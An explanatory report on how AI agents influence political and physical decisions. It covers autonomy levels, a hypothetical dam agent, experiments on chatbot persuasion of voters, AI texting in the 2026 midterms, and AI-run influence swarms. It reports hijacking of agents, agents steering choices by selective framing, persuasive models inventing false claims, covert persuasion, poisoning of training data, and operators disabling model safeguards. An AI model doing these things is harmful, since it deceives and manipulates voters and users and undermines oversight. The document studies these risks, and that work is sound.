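# Risks of AI agents influencing political and physical decision-making

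## What does it mean for an AI agent to influence or make a decision?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools or machines, with limited human direction. Companies now sell agents for errands and office work, but agents can also affect political decisions by persuading voters, advising officials or acting for citizens. They can act on the physical world through robots, vehicles, utilities and weapons. An agent may make a decision itself, or it may shape what a human decision-maker knows, which options seem available, or what happens after the decision.

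### From language model to agent

Most current agents run on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and produces text, code or commands. The model by itself only produces this output, so an agent adds software that acts on it. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model produces a command to use one of the tools, the software runs the command and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

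AI systems differ considerably in how much of that cycle the model controls. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the output selects between paths that a programmer wrote in advance, and at the third it selects a tool and fills in the settings. At the fourth, that of multi-step agents, the output also controls whether the cycle repeats, so people choose only which tools are available, and the system determines which to use, when and how. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper argues that systems of this kind should not be developed. On this account, control passes gradually from people to software, and no single level obviously marks the point at which a program becomes an agent.

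Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that people use "agent" for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a many-step objective independently, and one that adapts its behaviour over time. It quotes OpenAI's definition, which stresses independence, and Anthropic's, which stresses the model's control over how it does the task. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert), a summary of a 2025 symposium at Oxford, instead describes a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, technically an agent because it senses the temperature and acts on it, though a very narrow one. A robot vacuum cleaner needs some representation of the room, and a self-driving car needs vision, planning and a way to handle unfamiliar situations.

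OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are an example of what consumer agents can now do. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user has left the conversation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. It can also send messages and buy things. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, the Dot found the omission without a prompt, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

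While a Dot looks for useful work in the background, it can read the user's connected apps but cannot change anything in them. Users can also specify which actions a Dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Only the user can do some sensitive tasks, such as changing a password. Muse, a competing agent from Facebook's owner Meta, has similar restrictions. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* reports that Muse asks before sending an email or completing a purchase but does "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, so a person or a piece of software has to decide which tasks are low-risk.

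### The decision chain

Engineers who study how people work with machines have long divided automation by function. The classic paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can be manual, partly automated or fully automated. In public life, somebody usually also draws up alternatives and recommends one before the person with authority chooses, so it helps to split the middle of the sequence further. This gives a decision chain of five steps: information, options, recommendation, choice and execution.

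An AI agent makes a decision when it chooses the option itself. It influences a decision when a person chooses but the agent affects the outcome by performing another step in the decision process.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example that includes every step of a decision. A Dot detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less (information). It checks whether the store matches prices (options) and proposes a refund request (recommendation). The user approves (choice), and the Dot starts the request (execution). The user performs only the quickest of the five steps and chooses only from what the Dot presents. Few people would mind this when they could get $300 back, but if the store would also have taken the television back for a full refund and the Dot never checked, the user was not offered that option.

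The same thing can happen anywhere along the chain, even without a false statement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that researches the economic impact of AI for its user. In one version, the agent asks for login details when it needs them but otherwise ignores articles it cannot open, so the user may never learn what those articles would have added. Before writing the report, this agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a less autonomous version might ask what the user wants from the report. Both versions consult the user, but with the first, the user sees other formats only after rejecting the one the agent picked.

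A recommendation also influences the person's choice through the order of its arguments and the confidence of its wording. The person may exercise less judgment than it appears, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Many agents seek approval only for consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues note that an agent may have trouble reliably determining which actions those are. Such an agent takes any action it treats as routine without giving anyone the chance to decide.

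Executing a decision usually involves further choices, because instructions nearly always leave gaps. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* gives the case of a user who wants help negotiating a cheaper internet bill but would not want the agent to threaten cancellation without asking. The user has set the goal, but whoever writes the email chooses the tone, the timing and whether to make the threat, and these choices may well determine how the provider responds.

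People also influence decisions in this way. Civil servants write the papers from which ministers choose, and much of their power lies in what they leave out. So influence over a decision is not harmful in itself. A rough test of whether an agent influenced a decision is whether the person would have chosen differently if given a different selection of equally accurate and relevant facts and options. If so, the agent helped determine the outcome, even if someone else approved it.

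### Human in the loop, on the loop, or absent

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person must approve, or can stop, an agent's next action. Scales of human involvement are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry later defined levels of driving automation. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three arrangements.

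With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves the action. Muse, for example, sends an email only after the user agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. OpenAI plans to allow this in Dots with an activity view where users can see what their agent is working on and stop a task, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Operation is fully autonomous when nobody approves the action and nobody can intervene, as when a robot vacuum cleans an empty flat.

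The literature uses "fully autonomous" loosely, which causes some confusion. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term for systems that write and execute their own code beyond constraints set in advance. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They call an agent fully autonomous at the observer level, even though the observer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. An observer is on the loop while reading those logs and ready to use the switch, but not while asleep, even though the software is the same. Whether a human is on the loop therefore depends partly on whether someone is watching and has time to react.

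One product can also combine all three. A Dot reads through apps in the background without asking, but waits for approval before making a purchase. Once the activity view arrives, its user will also be able to watch other tasks and stop them. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much human involvement a given action has than how autonomous the agent is.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its ability. A developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a program whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised. The calculator program has more autonomy, but it can affect far less. Both properties matter for the risk of harm, and wide access to tools with little supervision is a risky combination.

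Simon and colleagues report that panellists at the Oxford symposium thought rigidly keeping a human in the loop for everything often defeats the purpose of having an agent, since much of its usefulness comes from not having to ask. Developers therefore tend to require approval only for a limited set of actions, and a lot then depends on whether they chose the right ones.

### Misuse, error and over-reliance

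An AI agent can cause harm because someone misuses it, because it makes errors or pursues the wrong goals, or because people rely on it too much.

Misuse covers both an owner who sets an agent to do something harmful and an outsider who takes one over. Mitchell and colleagues discuss "hijacking", in which a malicious third party instructs an agent to pass on confidential information. The agent may follow those instructions while working exactly as its developers built it to.

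AI agents can make mistakes without anyone acting maliciously. Language models can produce incorrect statements that look correct, and an agent that does so bases its next action on the error, so mistakes compound over a long task. An agent can also have its facts right but pursue the wrong goal. Tom's Guide warns that a user who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker has not asked for one to arrive tomorrow. An agent that treats the budget as an order may find a good machine at a fair price and pay correctly, but still do something its user did not want.

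Over-reliance can do damage even when the agent is nearly always right. People who have approved many sensible proposals may stop reading them, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. People who no longer practise a task may lose the skill they would need to check the agent's work, or to do the task themselves when the system is down. Political officials can also over-rely on an agent by letting it judge whose interests should come first. Even if the agent's facts are correct, that judgement is the officials' responsibility, and voters cannot remove an agent from office.

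These sources overlap in practice. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with an objective contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, which would combine a wrong goal with over-reliance. The distinction still matters because the sources need different remedies. Better passwords won't stop an agent from misreading its instructions. Greater accuracy reduces errors but can make over-reliance worse, because people have less reason to check the agent's work.

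### An invented example: the dam

Suppose a town council owns a dam a few miles upstream of the town. The council has installed an agent that reads rain forecasts and river gauges. The agent advises councillors on flood policy, drafts warnings to residents and can operate the dam's gates. To move a gate, it sends a command to an actuator, a part that turns commands into physical movement. Here, the actuator is the motor that raises and lowers the gate.

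Flood policy here mainly involves deciding how full to keep the reservoir when the wet season begins. A fuller reservoir holds more water for farms and for the summer but has less room to catch a flood. The agent collects rainfall records and estimates of past damage (information). It sets out three levels, 90, 80 and 70 percent full (options), and argues for 80 (recommendation). The council debates and votes for 80 (choice), and the agent turns the vote into a schedule of gate movements (execution).

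The council formally made the decision, but it might have chosen differently if the agent had listed 80, 65 and 50 percent instead. Councillors inclined towards the middle option might then have settled on 65 percent, leaving 35 percent of the reservoir free for flood water at the start of winter instead of 20 percent. Neither list contains a false figure. The choice of rainfall records could have had a similar effect if the agent's summary began the year after the last great flood.

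On the night of a storm, the same chain takes minutes. As the gauge readings rise, the agent compares an early release, which would flood some low fields, with holding the water back and risking a much larger release by morning. It recommends the early release. If the duty engineer is in the loop, the gates stay shut until the engineer approves. If the engineer is on the loop, the gates begin to open and the engineer can halt them. If the engineer has gone home and nobody has taken over, the agent is operating the dam fully autonomously, regardless of what the council's rules require. Unlike the council's flood policy, which can be amended at the next meeting, a release of water can't be undone.

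Suppose an AI agent drafts an evacuation warning based on a forecast that might support either "leave now" or "be ready to leave". An official changes a word or two and sends it, and each household then decides whether to go. The agent influences the official's decision and the households' decisions without making any of them.

Each source of harm could arise at this dam. A landowner who wants more water for irrigation could steal a password and instruct the agent to play down the flood risk in its advice to the council. An agent whose developers told it to waste as little water as possible might hold back a release for too long. Or a broken gauge might show the river lower than it is. The engineer, who has approved two hundred sound recommendations since the spring, might then approve the next one without reading it, even though the higher water is visible from the window.

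## How far can AI agents change what voters think and do?

The agent at the dam had only a few councillors to influence. To affect an election, an AI agent would have to reach many thousands of voters, persuade some of them, and either keep their support until polling day or get them to act immediately. Researchers have studied the persuasion step most closely, mainly in experiments where a language model chats with members of the public.

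In most of these experiments, participants rate a political statement or candidate, exchange messages with a model that tries to change their mind, and then rate the statement or candidate again. A control group talks with a model about something unrelated or has no conversation, so the researchers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The model pursues one goal over several turns but does not choose its audience or follow up afterwards, so the experiments test only part of what a campaigning agent would do.

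Studies usually report their results in percentage points, which can mean two things. Some report the average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of 10 points could mean that everybody moved a little and nobody changed sides. Others report the increase in the share of people who support a position, but neither measure is the share of votes that changed.

### Experiments during three elections

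Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the US experiment, in which 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Each then talked with a model that argued for a randomly chosen candidate. The researchers told the model to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

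After discussing policy with an AI chatbot, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Likely Harris voters moved less towards Trump, by 1.51 points according to Waldron or 2.3 according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points, possibly because their opinions of the candidates were less fixed than Americans' opinions of Trump and Harris.

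Waldron reports that the larger US effect was about four times that of campaign advertising tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison is shaky because the results come from different people in different years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they randomly assigned some participants to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds and others to chat with one of four models. Both presented arguments for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower, in-state tuition rate at public colleges. The video raised the share of people who supported this by 13.5 percentage points over a placebo, and the models raised it by 20.3 on average. The conversations took longer than the video, so some of the difference may come from greater attention.

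Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025, in which newer models argued against each participant's view on tuition or the minimum wage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6 and Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7. xAI's Grok 4 had the smallest, at 11.8. The margins of error on these combined figures overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. The models almost never refused the task, though Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead.

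### More claims, and more false ones

When Lin and colleagues stopped their model from using facts, it became much less persuasive. The largest study of AI persuasion so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), examined why. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The paper reports an average effect of 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale across the conditions tested. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

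The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information each model had about the person. Model scale and personalisation had fairly small effects, though both are common fears. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Personalisation, which gave the model the participant's initial opinion and sometimes details such as age and party, added less than half a point.

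Training for persuasion had a larger effect, at least with openly available models. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Anyone with modest equipment can run a model of that size, so a determined campaign could go ahead even if a large developer refused to help.

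The wording of the instructions also mattered. The researchers tried eight instructions, including one to tell stories and one to appeal to the participant's moral values. An instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the study, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

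Many of those claims were wrong. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional ones, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. It rated 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average condition.

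The false claims do not appear to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the election experiments, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If he is right, a campaign could spread a lot of false information without intending to.

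In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the models were instructed to stick to facts. Rand told Waldron that arguments using only accurate claims can still mislead by what they omit. The agent's selective rainfall records at the dam are an example.

Facts do not help every model, however. Chen and colleagues reused the same instruction to supply facts and found that it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest positive relationship with attitude change, while citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with it. This is only a correlation, since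 a model might well suggest action to people who are already changing their minds. Still, the results suggest that supplying more facts tends to increase persuasion only for particular models under particular instructions.

### Against canvassers and champion debaters

People have always tried to persuade voters, so a model matters most if it can persuade them better or more cheaply than people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several commercial models with five groups of human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the issues, did about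 eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift compared with control (points, 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
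| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Instruction to supply facts | About 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 laypeople and debaters reliably beat the AI. During coaching, the debaters could read the AI's instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

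The researchers then made the AI keep its replies to about the debaters' length and wait about as long as they did before replying. In the first experiment, it had answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the new limits, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

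This is probably because the restricted AI could fit less into the conversation. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these two ratings fell about twice as far as their ratings of enjoyment. Claim for claim, the AI seems to have been no more persuasive than a good debater. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, because both changed together. A human campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might also have narrowed the gap, but the software prevented pasting.

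Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Voters therefore can't be expected to filter out a model's errors by instinct, particularly when it makes 37 claims in 15 minutes.

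Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the earlier *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A conversation in the week before an election should therefore matter far more than the same conversation months earlier, unless the agent keeps talking to the voter. Nobody has established whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

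### Changing minds and getting people to act

A person can agree with a campaign and still not vote. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) therefore measured what people did. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on issues such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or tree protection. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The control group chatted about a neutral topic.

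The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 responses) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 responses), which used a new set of strategies. These figures are based on completed signatures, so unlike the attitude ratings, they measure a change in behavior.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition but the least effective for getting people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A model that could mix all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Its options included asking people to commit in small steps and helping them plan exactly when and how they would act.

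One reason is that opinions changed mainly among participants who did not support the petition at first, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Someone who has always wanted to protect trees can hardly become much more convinced, but may never have signed anything about it. Political scientists similarly distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. An AI that is good at mobilising supporters could affect turnout without changing anyone's opinion.

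A modest correlation would have been hard to detect, because the researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, where the effects on signing all lay within 7.5 points of each other. The finding is still strong evidence against using an attitude study to predict how many people will act.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether conversations could increase charitable donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving a signature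 or a few pence is also a much smaller step than voting for a different presidential candidate.

### Who would talk to it?

Most participants in these experiments came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Unlike voters at home, they were paid to read long messages about the minimum wage.

Ben Tappin, who worked on all three of the Hackenburg studies, makes a more general version of this objection in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025). He argues that a message's total effect depends on both how many people it reaches and how far it moves each of them, and that reach varies much more. Popular content may reach a hundred times as many people as typical content, but hardly any message is a hundred times as persuasive. Suppose one message changes the minds of 1% of the million people who read it, while another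 changes the minds of 5% of 20,000 readers. The first wins over 10,000 people and the second 1,000.

A field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026), supports the objection. It gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up in ordinary use. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from no effect in a study of this size, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

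The form of persuasion that worked therefore needed the user's attention, while the one that users didn't have to agree to had little effect. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. But the study covered only one policy and measured opinions. No published field experiment appears to have tested a current AI agent's effect on real votes. Turnout would be easier to measure than vote choice, since US states record who voted but not whom they voted for.

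Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion found in studies is not appearing in the real world at all. The 2026 US midterms offer some support. Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and strategists saw little sign that the ads had made a difference. But the models in experiments were persuasive because they could respond to people, which an advertisement can't do. There was also no control group, so we can't know whether those candidates would have lost by more without the ads.

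Getting voters' attention is easier when they start the conversation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, a newspaper report in Arabic, describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users in October 2026. About 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Once users had explained their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers did not assess whether the recommendations were accurate or biased. Among US adults overall, only 8% told the Pew Research Center that they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Covert networks of AI-run accounts instead seek attention by posting where people are already reading.

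### Texting agents in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns have begun to use AI agents that hold text conversations with voters. The agents draw their answers from speeches, press releases and policy statements that the campaign supplies. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a Republican strategist says that a person usually writes the opening message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. At Vector Political, a Democratic firm, a second bot checks each answer before it goes out.

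The agent also collects information about voters. Convos, which supplies the software, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). CBS News reports that campaigns receive the score and can read the conversation, then decide whom to contact again. The agent thus influences the campaign's decisions as well as the voter's. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, made unusual use of the scores by telephoning many of the people who disagreed with him most.

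Campaigns have paid for AI that texts with voters. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, spent $170,000 on a platform called Daisychain, the Hindustan Times reported. Other companies in the business have avoided the technology. The head of Peerly, which runs a conventional texting service, said that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, and Scale to Win, a progressive firm, worried that a bot would say something false or horrific in the candidate's voice. Most states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

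Few people answer campaign texts from AI agents. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the agent. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an agent text more than 1.1 million people before the April 2026 election, and just over 10,000 replied (about 0.9%). Taylor won easily, so the texts are unlikely to have decided the race.

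Vector's partner Marty Santalucia told CBS News that between 10% and 20% of those who do reply continue for at least an hour. He described one woman who told the agent about her parents' racism, a story she said she had never shared with anyone. His account suggests real engagement, but he sells the service, and the account doesn't show how anyone voted.

Texting agents may also be less persuasive than the AI in the experiments. Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Short messages may suit a phone, but AI's advantage over the debaters came from writing at greater length. Vector trains its agents in deep canvassing, a technique of extended and sympathetic listening. In the *Science* study, models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. The agents' main advantage over volunteers may be that they can hold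 thousands of conversations at once.

### A worked example

By the time of the CBS News report, Vector had sent more than 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 12 for every 1,000 texts. Suppose those conversations led 2% of the people in them to vote for the agent's candidate instead of the opponent. The 2% is an assumption, since no experiment has measured it.

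On that assumption, the agents changed 700 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would have moved by 1,400 if all 700 voters had lived in one district, but they were spread across the firm's clients. If only 0.5% switched, the number falls to 175 votes, and if 10% did, it rises to 3,500. A campaign would need slightly more than 5,000 switches to overturn a lead of 10,000 in a single state. At the 2% rate, that means about 250,000 conversations and, at Vector's rate, more than 21 million texts.

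Ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. If Vector's 3 million texts went to 1 million people and had the same effect, 2,500 more people would vote. If 70% of those extra voters favoured the sender's candidate, the margin would move by 1,000 votes, which is not much less than in the first calculation, even without any conversation.

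Getting more people to reply would change the result faster than improving the agent's arguments. Santalucia told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond to texts. That is much higher than the rate calculated from the firm's totals, perhaps because it counts people rather than messages and includes very short replies. If 5% of the 3 million texts had led to full conversations, the same 2% success rate across those 150,000 conversations would give 3,000 changed votes. To change that many votes in the original 35,000 conversations, an agent would have to become more than four times as persuasive.

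A company that runs a popular assistant could reach voters without sending any texts. Pew's 8% means that more than 20 million American adults looked for election information from chatbots. If an assistant's slant changed the vote of one in a thousand of them, again an invented figure, more than 20,000 votes would change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that developers can influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to the technology.

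## Can networks of AI agents run political influence campaigns by themselves?

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape public opinion that hides who is behind it, for example by posting on social media through accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens. A large operation used to need a staff to write the posts and run the accounts. In 2026, operators in several countries handed much of that work to AI agents. The agents ran crude campaigns with little human help, but the operations that spread furthest still depended on human staff and established media outlets.

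### What counts as a swarm

An AI swarm is a group of AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt with little human direction. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, give a five-part definition of a malicious one:

1. Its agents keep their identities and remember past exchanges.
2. They work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
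3. They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies.
4. They need minimal human oversight.
5. They can operate across several platforms.

An ordinary botnet lacks most of these features. Its accounts repeat a message on a schedule that a person has set, and they can't reply to readers who disagree.

A campaign can have some features of a swarm without the others, so *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use a model to write or translate posts. At the second, they direct a set of accounts with different invented identities. At the third, agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute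 the work among themselves. Someone who only uses a model to write posts is at the first level, and isn't running a swarm, even if they publish ten thousand of them.

### How a false consensus would form

Suppose the landowner from the dam example wants the council to keep the reservoir fuller, and hires a firm that runs a swarm of AI agents. The agents first create 100 imaginary residents, including a retired teacher and a keen angler. They keep track of what each resident has said, so they can talk to neighbours in that role for months without contradicting themselves.

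The agents then find the online groups that discuss the river and identify their influential members. They join those groups and adjust the argument to each one, such as by writing about irrigation for farmers and summer water shortages for parents.

Next, the agents test their messages. They post several versions of an argument and reuse the ones that get the most replies. Schroeder and colleagues expect that a swarm could run millions of small tests, while a campaign's staff might compare a handful of slogans in a week.

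Finally, the accounts like and answer each other's posts. The platform's ranking software treats this activity as a sign of interest and shows the posts to more people. Residents now see farmers, parents and anglers, who rarely agree, apparently agreeing about the reservoir.

Suppose 300 real residents comment, and 180 of them (60%) want the reservoir kept lower to leave more room for flood water. If the 100 agents each add a comment in favour of a fuller reservoir, 220 of the 400 comments (55%) support the landowner's side. A councillor reading the comments would then see a majority for a fuller reservoir, even though no resident had changed their mind.

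People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, but a large group's judgement is informative only if its members reach their views independently. The 100 accounts all repeat one person's view. Some residents may adopt it because it looks popular and then repeat it themselves, which would make part of the consensus real. Even if none do, misleading the councillor might be enough for the landowner.

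### Text written for future models

A swarm could also publish text meant to influence other AI models. Developers train language models on text collected from the web, so an operator who publishes the same false story on hundreds of websites may get many copies into the training data. If the developer doesn't filter them out, the next model learns the story as though many sources had reported it. Chatbots that search the web can also find the pages immediately, without retraining. Researchers call this practice large language model (LLM) grooming.

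Schroeder and colleagues think that a pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda is already publishing articles to influence what AI models tell their users. The network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, and its sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that people aren't the intended readers. This is an inference about the operators' purpose, and it doesn't show that the articles have changed any model's answers.

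There is better evidence that such text could have an effect. In a 2026 study cited in the October paper by Schroeder and colleagues, Waight and others found media coordinated by the Chinese state in training data. When they trained openly available models on more of it, the models' output became more favourable towards Chinese leaders and institutions. Developers can filter out material from operations they know about, as Meta says it does, but they may not notice a new network of sites until after training.

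### The first campaigns run by agents

A campaign can be judged separately on how much the agents did alone, how many people they reached and whether anyone's opinion changed. The investigations published in 2026 contain a fair amount about autonomy and some rough measures of reach, but none of them measured opinions.

The strongest claims about autonomy come from *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation published in September. US officials told the reporters that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents from openly available Chinese models. The agents reportedly handled every stage of the campaigns, from opening fake accounts to coordinating messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. Investigators traced the Iranian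 and Chinese campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of these companies, said that it bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts were operational. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that the agents commented on posts to increase engagement, though Sellek said they had little success. Shortly before a national election, some of their posts supported Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposed him.

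Sellek says this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns. In *"צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין*, a Hebrew report by the Israeli news site Ynet, Sellek adds that the model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement, and that the company should have told the platforms. A Meta spokesperson said the activity appeared to be an attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and that automated systems had removed most of them. Posting on both sides would fit either an experiment or a campaign meant to inflame an argument. Whatever the purpose, if Sellek's description is accurate, agents can run about a thousand accounts and decide what to say, though they may not attract an audience.

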